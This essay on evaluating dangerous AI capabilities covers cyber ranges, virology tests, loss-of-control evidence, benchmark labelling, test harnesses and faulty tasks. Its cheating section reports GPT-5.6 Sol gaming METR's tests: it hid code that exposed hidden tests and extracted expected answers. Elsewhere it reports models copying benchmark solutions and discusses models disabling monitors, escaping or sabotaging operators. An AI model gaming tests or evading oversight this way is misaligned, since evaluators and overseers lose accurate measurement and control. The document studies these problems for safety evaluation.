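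AISI began with public CTF challenges and later replaced them with its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks.

The Decoder reported that the range The Last Ones has about 20 computers on four subnets. A model starts with access to the network but no login, and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. To do this, it must look for weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar software works. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the milestones allow partial credit. AISI estimated that a person would need 20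 hours for the whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Without partial credit, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that never got past the first machine. The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's first result as two complete runs in ten, and AISI later reported three.

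| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
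| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Completing a long attack is much harder than completing any one of its steps. If the 32 steps were independent and a model succeeded at each 95% of the time, it would finish only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). It would need about 96% per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% to finish 60%. Real steps are not independent, and a model can usually retry a failed one, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests how a model can do very well on tests of separate skills and still fail most of its attacks, and how a small improvement per step might then double its success rate.

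AISI's results on separate skills are consistent with this. Only six tasks in its suite of narrow tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Results on the suite now hardly differ between models this capable, whereas one of the two finished The Last Ones twice as often as the other.

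If a model fails early in an end-to-end task, the result doesn't show whether it could have completed the later steps. Cooling Tower is a cyber range for testing attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed there, AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A separate task that started at the industrial controls would have shown whether it could attack them.

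It makes sense to use both kinds of task, and some testers do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular ran one suite of single, well-scoped challenges and another of multi-stage attacks. A third suite used real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

The Last Ones is still not a good match for OpenAI's High threshold, which mentions a "reasonably hardened" target. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

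Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, is much closer. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for the office, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on the machines among its defences. AISI did not plant a way in. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it in every run that they finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Building an end-to-end task evidently costs much more than running it, and the best models could solve this one as soon as it was ready.

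Planting no flaw made the test more realistic but failure harder to interpret. If no model had got in, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network had no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative mainly because the Astra models later succeeded.

Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router that let the models pose as machines inside the network, so AISI in effect tested an intruder who had already got past the outer defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and another inside. The range had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. An accurate tag for the December results would be something like "takes control of a hardened company network from a position inside it, against automatic defences only".

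### Biology on paper

Automatic tests in biology are mostly written questions, because a program can't watch someone work at a laboratory bench. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions test knowledge that could interest someone with bad intentions, so a score measures how much of that knowledge a model has.

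The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the July 2026 version, 172 of which require images. A text-only model therefore skips more than 60% of the test.

Guessing rarely works in the recommended format. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right set. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary question with four options.

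Even if a model answers every question perfectly, much of a biological threshold remains untested. Laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to put into words, so a beginner who has read the right advice may still carry it out badly. The Frontier Model Forum gives laboratory skill as an example of a possible bottleneck for novices. If it is one, a test should measure whether the model helps novices carry out procedures, rather than whether it can describe them, and this requires a trial with people.

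A written virology test also cannot measure access to materials, but for a different reason. Access depends on suppliers, laws and checks on customers, which the test does not include. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers making or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it, and the test provides almost no evidence about obtaining or deploying one.

Written questions are therefore more useful for ruling a capability out than for establishing it. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed will probably tutor a beginner poorly, but a correct explanation doesn't show what the beginner would achieve with the model's help. A fair tag would be "answers written questions about virology methods", and readers would need other evidence about weapons.

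### Thresholds that resist the procedure

Some thresholds can't be turned into tasks, however much effort goes into the threat model. For example, Anthropic's research threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. This measures how quickly a company's work is moving, and the same model can double the pace at one company but not at another.

A model with the same scores on programming tasks can speed up research by different amounts in different laboratories. Suppose programming takes 40% of one laboratory's research time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. A model that makes programming ten times faster cuts the total time to 64% of what it was (60% + 4%), so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming could not double the pace, because the waiting would remain. In a laboratory where programming takes 70% of the time, the same model cuts the total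 to 37% and makes research 2.7 times as fast. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's July 2026 revision of the threshold addressed the same problem.

The other way to meet the threshold, replacing the company's researchers, is closer to an ability, so tasks can still provide a warning. A model that can't finish a week-long research project is not about to replace those researchers. Once models start to pass such tasks, the developer has to measure its own progress instead.

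Loss of control poses another difficulty because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. Testers can measure ability by instructing a model to switch off the software that monitors it and seeing whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they need to see whether the model would do so during ordinary work without being instructed to.

Rare behaviour would also take many tests to catch. If a model sabotaged its operators' work in one session out of 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. This holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

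In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of its subject, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion. The team rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a description of the evidence and not a probability. Their evidence comes only from models available up to mid-2025.

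More studies may not fix this. Uuk and colleagues think a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, to find out whether a model would escape, a tester would have to give it a real chance to do so. A benchmark can include tasks that test the abilities involved, but a model that solves them all may still behave well, so the tag should not imply that it would misbehave.

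The procedure also doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, since there is no threat model to split up. Goemans and colleagues would handle these by monitoring how people use a model after release and revising the safety case if something new turns up. They concede that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product. A developer can't really withdraw a model whose files anyone can download.

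### Who gets to see the tasks

Researchers normally publish a benchmark so that others can check and use it, but publishing dangerous-capability tasks can make the test unreliable and help people who want to cause harm.

Tasks or solutions that end up in a model's training data spoil the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built an internal version.

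Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that malicious actors could use a public test to optimise for the harmful ability. This is a serious worry for a hacking range, a simulated network that automatically reports success, because a developer can let a model practise on it thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked. A list of written questions is less useful for training, though someone could still use it to check whether they had taught a model the subject.

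Public tasks do make it easier for outsiders to compare methods. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly for research on unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and *Distinguishable Deletion* tests its own method on it.

One way to limit the danger is to publish only harmless proxies, as the Virology Capabilities Test does to some extent by excluding explicitly hazardous material. This approach preserves the most outside scrutiny, because critics can read every question and object to flawed ones. But it weakens the link to the threshold, since somebody has to argue that skill with the harmless version carries over to the harmful one. Harmless questions also leak into training data as easily as any others.

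Private test sets solve the leakage problem as long as they stay private, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished tasks. But a reader can't tell whether private tasks are too easy, broken or irrelevant to the threshold. People outside AISI know about the router fault in Zero Energy, for example, because AISI told them. A developer that owns both the model and the test is also free to choose tasks that its model does badly on, a temptation that Goemans and colleagues warned about.

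Restricted access is a compromise in which the owner shows the tasks to vetted reviewers under conditions. AISI had outside help with Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps worked on the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. Reviewers like these can find errors that the public can't, but there are few of them, and the owner usually chooses them and decides what they may publish.

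The best arrangement for a benchmark with tagged tasks is probably to keep the dangerous tasks with a body that doesn't develop models, and to publish everything about them that would not help an attacker. That could include the threat model, the step each task represents, the starting access, the defences, how long people took and the reviewers' objections. The maintainers could also release harmless tasks after replacing them, so that outsiders could at least check whether the old scores were meaningful. A retired hacking range would have to stay private, because attackers could still practise on it.

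## Labelling tasks that already exist

A range like Zero Energy takes months to build, but developers routinely run their models on public benchmarks that together contain hundreds of thousands of questions. If enough of those questions test dangerous capabilities, somebody could make a tagged benchmark just by finding and labelling them. Few people would want to read 200,000 questions, but a language model can label them cheaply.

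### Dangerous capabilities in six popular benchmarks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. The labels were 13 capabilities and 9 propensities taken from the EU Code. The aim was to find out whether the tests that developers usually report could serve as evidence that a model complies with the Code.

Five of the six benchmarks were chosen from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of very hard questions written by academic experts.

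Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the questions. It received each question with its correct answer and a one-line definition of every category. It had to apply a label if the question tested the category directly, if a correct answer necessarily demonstrated it, or if the category was the question's main focus. A question could get several labels or none. In the published example, a puzzle from Humanity's Last Exam, the task is to find the shortest way to push a boulder across a grid. Gemini gave it a single label, for long-horizon planning.

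| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Offensive cyber | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam knowledge in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 29 | 16 |
| BBQ | social bias | 58,492 | 0 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 10,962 | 0 | 1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | problems that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 2,500 | 2 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 790 | 0 | 0 |
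| **Total** | | **194,955** | **31** | **17** |

Gemini found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automating AI research. It assigned five questions to autonomy, more than 100,000 to a tendency to hallucinate, and about 56,000 to discriminatory bias.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks cannot, on their own, provide the evidence the Code requires. That is very plausible for these six benchmarks. An exam question can't test whether a model hides its actions from a supervisor, because a model answering one takes no actions and has no supervisor.

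### How well the labeller agreed with experts

To check Gemini's labels, five researchers labelled 597 of the questions themselves. Agreement between Gemini and the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose an expert and a model each apply a label to 100 of 1,000 questions, and 78 of their choices are the same. They disagree about 44 questions, so they agree on 95.6%. But if each had picked 100 questions at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly because both leave most questions unlabelled. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieve:

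κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.956 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.76

A model that never applied the label would agree with the expert on 90% of the questions and get a kappa of zero.

By a common convention, 0.75 counts as "substantial" agreement. Whether it is good enough for this job depends on how well the researchers agreed with each other. If two experts also reach only 0.75, Gemini is about as good as another expert, but if they reach 0.95, it is clearly worse. Prandi and colleagues don't report this figure, though they could have calculated it, because at least two of them labelled about 120 of the questions independently.

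The larger problem is that the sample probably had almost no questions in the dangerous categories. The researchers drew 317 questions from MMLU, 160 from BBQ and 30 from each of the other four. If Gemini's counts are roughly right, a sample like this would contain on average 0.1 questions on offensive cyber and 0.05 on CBRN. Even if Gemini had missed nine-tenths of the cyber questions in the corpus, the sample would probably include only one. The kappa of 0.75 is therefore almost no evidence about the dangerous categories.

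By the same arithmetic, the sample would have about 47 capability labels, about 34 of them for processing multiple modalities, such as images or sound. Prandi and colleagues call those labels highly misleading. Gemini applied them to 6,649 MMLU questions because the questions mention visual things such as diagrams, although MMLU consists of text. If the kappa pools all the capabilities, Gemini could hardly have reached 0.75 unless the experts had often applied the same wrong label, so the high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

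### Problems with the counts

The MMLU figure of 115,700 is surprising, because the test that developers normally report has 14,042 questions. The most likely explanation is that the researchers labelled everything in the standard download, which also contains 1,531 validation questions, 285 example questions and 99,842 auxiliary training questions from other sources. Together with the test questions, these add up to exactly 115,700. If so, more than half of the corpus is training material that isn't used to score models. This would distort all the percentages, but it can't explain the zeros, since extra questions can only add labels.

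The counts for Humanity's Last Exam look worse. Gemini supposedly labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, and none of the 192,455 questions in the other benchmarks. But solving the boulder puzzle doesn't show whether a model would hurt anyone.

Two other propensities have nearly the same count on this benchmark, with 1,852 questions for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliable performance. Gemini may have given the same three labels to three-quarters of the questions, or the harmful-deployment count may be a clerical error. The propensity counts for Humanity's Last Exam add up to 5,584, but the printed total is 3,717, which is exactly the sum without the harmful-deployment labels and 15 power-seeking labels. Either way, Prandi and colleagues accept the count without question and praise the benchmark for testing harmful deployment.

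The number also affects their estimates for whole risks. They estimate that 3,396 questions, or 1.7% of the corpus, cover CBRN risks. More than half of these are the harmful-deployment questions, most of the rest are labelled for lawlessness, and only 17 concern CBRN capabilities.

Their 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation is even less informative. Only 642 questions have the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving. Nearly all the others count because they have a hallucination or bias label, and Gemini often labelled a factual question as a hallucination test just because a model could get it wrong. The researchers also added up labels, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice.

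"Zero coverage" describes the six benchmarks they chose. They left out programming tests such as HumanEval because they considered them of little direct relevance to safety. Programming is a large part of AI research, so it is less surprising that they found nothing on automating AI research. In their survey of developers' documents, they also found tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and these are not in the corpus either. Adding WMDP alone could have raised the cyber count from 31 to around 2,000.

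Prandi and colleagues reply that they were studying the benchmarks developers most often cite in public, and that confidential tests by outside organisations are not part of public accountability. This is a fair point, but developers also publish results from dangerous-capability tests in their system cards, and a regulator would presumably read those too.

### Finding rare tasks

Even a very accurate labeller can be nearly useless for a rare category. Suppose 50 of 100,000 tasks really test offensive cyber skills. A labeller finds 90% of them and wrongly tags only 1% of the rest:

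- correct tags: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- false tags: 0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000

The labeller classifies 99% of all the tasks correctly, but only about 4% of the tasks it tags as cyber are cyber tasks. A model's score on the tagged tasks would therefore mostly measure something other than cyber capability. For even half of the cyber tags to be correct, the labeller could wrongly tag only about one in every 2,200 ordinary tasks.

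Gemini seems to have avoided this flood of false labels in the dangerous categories. It used the cyber label only 31 times in 194,955 questions, so at most 31 cyber labels can be false. The instruction to ignore tangential connections probably helped. The number of relevant questions it missed is unknown. MMLU has subjects on computer security and virology, yet Gemini gave it only 29 cyber labels and 16 CBRN labels. Most of the other questions in those subjects may well deserve no label, since knowing how a virus copies itself is far from being able to build a weapon, but someone would have to read them to check.

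False tags are fairly easy to remove. In the invented example, experts could read the 1,045 tagged tasks and remove the wrong tags. At two minutes per task, this would take about 35 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours for all 100,000 tasks. If experts will review the tags, the labeller should tag a task when in doubt, because the experts won't see any task it leaves untagged.

Missed tasks are much harder to detect. The labeller missed five of the almost 99,000 tasks it left untagged, so experts who checked a random thousand of those would almost certainly find none of the five. A better method is to mix in tasks whose category is already known. If maintainers added 200 hazardous questions from WMDP and the labeller found 180, they could estimate that it finds about 90% of hazardous tasks. The estimate may be too high, because questions from a benchmark about weapons are probably easier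 to recognise than a lone hazardous question in a chemistry exam. It would still be far more informative than a kappa from a sample with no hazardous questions.

### Rating what a task demands

Even a correct label gives only a task's topic. One cyber task might be a question about what a phishing email is, while another might require a model to take over Zero Energy. If a benchmark had 29 cyber tasks of the first kind and one of the second, a model could score 29 out of 30 while failing the only task on which success would be worrying.

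In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a finer method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rate how much of each ability a task demands instead of sorting tasks by topic. They rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (the highest).

Eleven of the scales measure mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or recognising what one doesn't know. Five measure knowledge, such as that of the natural sciences. The other two measure things that make a task harder without requiring more ability: how unusual the task is, and how long a competent person would need for it. The time scale is similar to measuring difficulty by first solve time. A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

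Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels and gives three examples of each. One illustration is a well-known psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated the tasks, and five people rated a sample of them. The people's average agreement with each other was 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means agreement no better than random. If random ratings would spread evenly over the six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. The five then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues describe the 0.86 as the same index in one passage and as a rank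 correlation in another. The difference would matter for a safety threshold, because a labeller that rated every task one level too high could still have a perfect rank correlation.

### From ratings to an ability profile

Once the tasks have ratings, Zhou and colleagues run a model on all of them and estimate its ability on each scale separately. To estimate ability in natural science, for example, they first select the tasks whose natural science rating is at least as high as their rating on every other scale. They leave out a level-4 science question that also requires level-5 mathematics, because a model might fail it only because its mathematics is too weak.

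They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3 in natural science. The usual formula for such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the demand of the task, and a sets how steep the curve is. With θ = 4.3 and an invented steepness of 1.5, the model would solve about 88% of level-3 tasks, 61% of level-4 tasks and 26% of level-5 tasks.

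Unlike an average score, this estimate does not depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Llama solved 62% of the selected science tasks. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 tasks, its average would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. This would be useful for the "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues wanted, because maintainers could add harder tasks every year and still compare new models with old ones.

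Ability is the task level at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. This is a disadvantage for safety purposes because a model with a cyber ability of 4.3 would still solve some level-5 tasks, and an attacker can keep trying.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Researchers can test demand ratings against results, which is another advantage over topic labels. If the ratings capture what makes tasks hard, they should predict which new tasks a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using only the 18 demand levels and the guessing figure. They compared these predictors with a small language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor based on a numerical summary of the words.

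Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Trained language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual task | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
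| Any task of that kind | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Any task from that benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the demand levels are no better than the trained language model's on familiar material, but they are better on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is the harder and more useful case. The predicted probabilities were off by less than four percentage points on average, even on unfamiliar benchmarks.

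Still, 0.747 means the predictor gets the order wrong about a quarter of the time, and it did worse on some of the strongest models. On unseen benchmarks it scored 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few tasks hard enough for the best models. That shortage must be much worse for 2026 models, and anyone using the method for dangerous capabilities would need mostly hard tasks.

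### Tasks that need several abilities

Most realistic attacks require more than one ability, and a single tag doesn't show which of them a model lacks. Suppose the twelve-computer task requires level 3 in cyber skill and level 4 in planning. One model is at level 5 in cyber skill and level 2 in planning, and another is the reverse. Both will probably fail, and a benchmark with only a "cyber" tag would record the same result for both.

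The first model is more worrying because a human attacker could supply the plan. A modest improvement in planning might also be enough for its next version to pass, and its cyber score would then jump even though it had learned nothing new about hacking. A demand profile would give some warning of this.

Benchmarks often require abilities that their designers didn't intend to test. According to Zhou and colleagues, one set of civil-service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but makes considerable demands on nearly every scale. Some tests of reasoning about time had tasks that were all about equally difficult, so they could not distinguish a moderately good model from an excellent one.

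A model can also solve a task without the ability it is tagged with. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) that a scholar and an answer key both score 100% on an exam. A task supports a claim about an ability only if it can't be solved without that ability, which they think may be impossible to prove. ADeLe's scale for how unusual a task is helps a little, because a model is less likely to have memorised an unusual task.

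### A scale for danger

None of ADeLe's 18 scales concerns danger. The natural-science scale groups biology with physics and astronomy, so a model's score of 4.3 might come mostly from physics. The scale closest to manipulation covers understanding other minds, and most of the benchmarks don't require that ability at all. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write in the supplement to the *Nature* version that the work is purely about capabilities, and they leave "safety" demands to future research.

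Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the method to propensities, using harmless ones such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. A propensity needs a different curve because a model can fail by having too much of it or too little. For example, if a red pot contains $100 and a blue one $101, a slight preference for red makes the model choose wrongly, but if the blue pot contains $200, only a strong preference does.

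They also had to write new, easy questions. On ordinary datasets, they explain, success usually depends on things other than propensities, which barely show in the results. This is another reason to doubt the propensity labels in *Bench-2-CoP*, nearly all of which are on ordinary exam questions or questions about bias. For example, many of the questions that Gemini labelled for misalignment come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories.

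Somebody could write a similar rubric for a dangerous capability. An invented one for offensive cyber skills might look like this:

| Level | What the task demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about attacking computers |
| 1 | Knowing common terms, such as "phishing" |
| 2 | Using a published tool against one unprotected machine |
| 3 | Moving through a small network that nobody defends |
| 4 | Getting past automatic defences on a hardened network |
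| 5+ | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |

The twelve-computer task would be level 3 and Zero Energy level 4. OpenAI's High threshold would be around level 4 and its Critical threshold at level 5+. A separate table could link the thresholds to the levels, as with the plain capability tags.

Existing benchmarks would supply many tasks for the low levels of this scale but very few for the high ones. Probably none of the 31 cyber questions that Gemini found goes far beyond level 1 or 2, since 29 of them come from a multiple-choice exam. The rubric would show maintainers where the gaps are, but they would still have to build the tasks for levels 4 and 5. The rubric's examples for those levels might also be hazardous, so the maintainers might have to keep part of the rubric private.

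A labeller that reads a task's description can rate only the solution the task's designers intended. It would have put Zero Energy at level 4 because of the network's defences, without knowing about the misconfigured router. Maintainers would have to correct such ratings after seeing how models solved the tasks.

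## Running the tasks so that a low score can be trusted

A low score on the tagged tasks is often the most important result for safety decisions, because a developer can use it to argue that its model is below a threshold and doesn't need stronger safeguards. A test used this way is called a rule-out test.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A model that fails the twelve-computer task may lack the skill, but a poor harness, a faulty task, a refusal or a tight time limit could also explain the failure.

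### The harness

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and summarised the conversation when it got too long.

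OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already investigated this with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn, and it eventually lost access to its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

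Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with a good memory than at the highest setting without one. Scores in the Standard column don't rise steadily, and a tester who had tried only "low" would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%.

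ARC Prize publishes both figures because they have different uses. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, so it is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

A safety threshold should use the higher figure because an attacker will choose whatever setup works best, and these two settings are ordinary features that OpenAI offers its customers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It similarly says that testers should always score answers in the same way, but may need different prompts and settings for each model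 to find out what it can do.

Today's best harness may not be the best in six months, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating the result as valid for a limited time. But if testers keep adjusting the harness until the model passes these particular tasks, the score may overstate what the model can do on other tasks. They can avoid this by adjusting the harness on practice tasks and running the real ones only at the end.

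OpenAI found the memory problem by reading records of Sol's attempts. It had reason to look, because the low score was embarrassing for a model that had done well on much harder problems. A company doesn't have the same reason to look for a fault when a model scores low on a hacking test, because the low score spares it the expense of stronger safeguards. Somebody outside the company should probably read the records from such tests too.

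### Cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using any strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

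| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A smaller, invented case shows where such differences come from. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, a model solves four and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other three. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without the opportunity to cheat, it might have solved none of the three or all of them, so its score could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%.

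Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removes the most informative tasks if it cheats mainly on hard ones. METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

In a rule-out test, testers should count cheating as success, because a model that took a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring how much useful work a model will do, but here it could underestimate the model's abilities. Testers should accept a low score only if it stays low with cheating counted as success. Otherwise they have to close the loophole and run the task again.

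By this rule, METR's test could not rule anything out, because 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks measure reliably. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

In a cyber test, the way a model cheats may show the dangerous ability. Suppose a model ignores the backup server in the twelve-computer task and breaks into the program that scores the test. It has failed the task, but it has also hacked a real system that nobody had set up as a target.

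### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model has to change a program as the problem describes, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults.

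The 59.4% applies only to those difficult problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, though the 362 problems outside that group might also have faults. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed problems, was a test that required implementation details the description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

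If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their programming ability might have had little to do with why they fell short of a perfect score. However, OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which raises scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Experienced engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

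Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that mostly lower scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, reasonably close to that 25%.

But the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If a quarter of the tasks rejected correct solutions, no model could score much above 75% without cheating. Some of the "broken" tasks may only be difficult, or models may have got some answers without solving the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* supports the second explanation. It reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied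 solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

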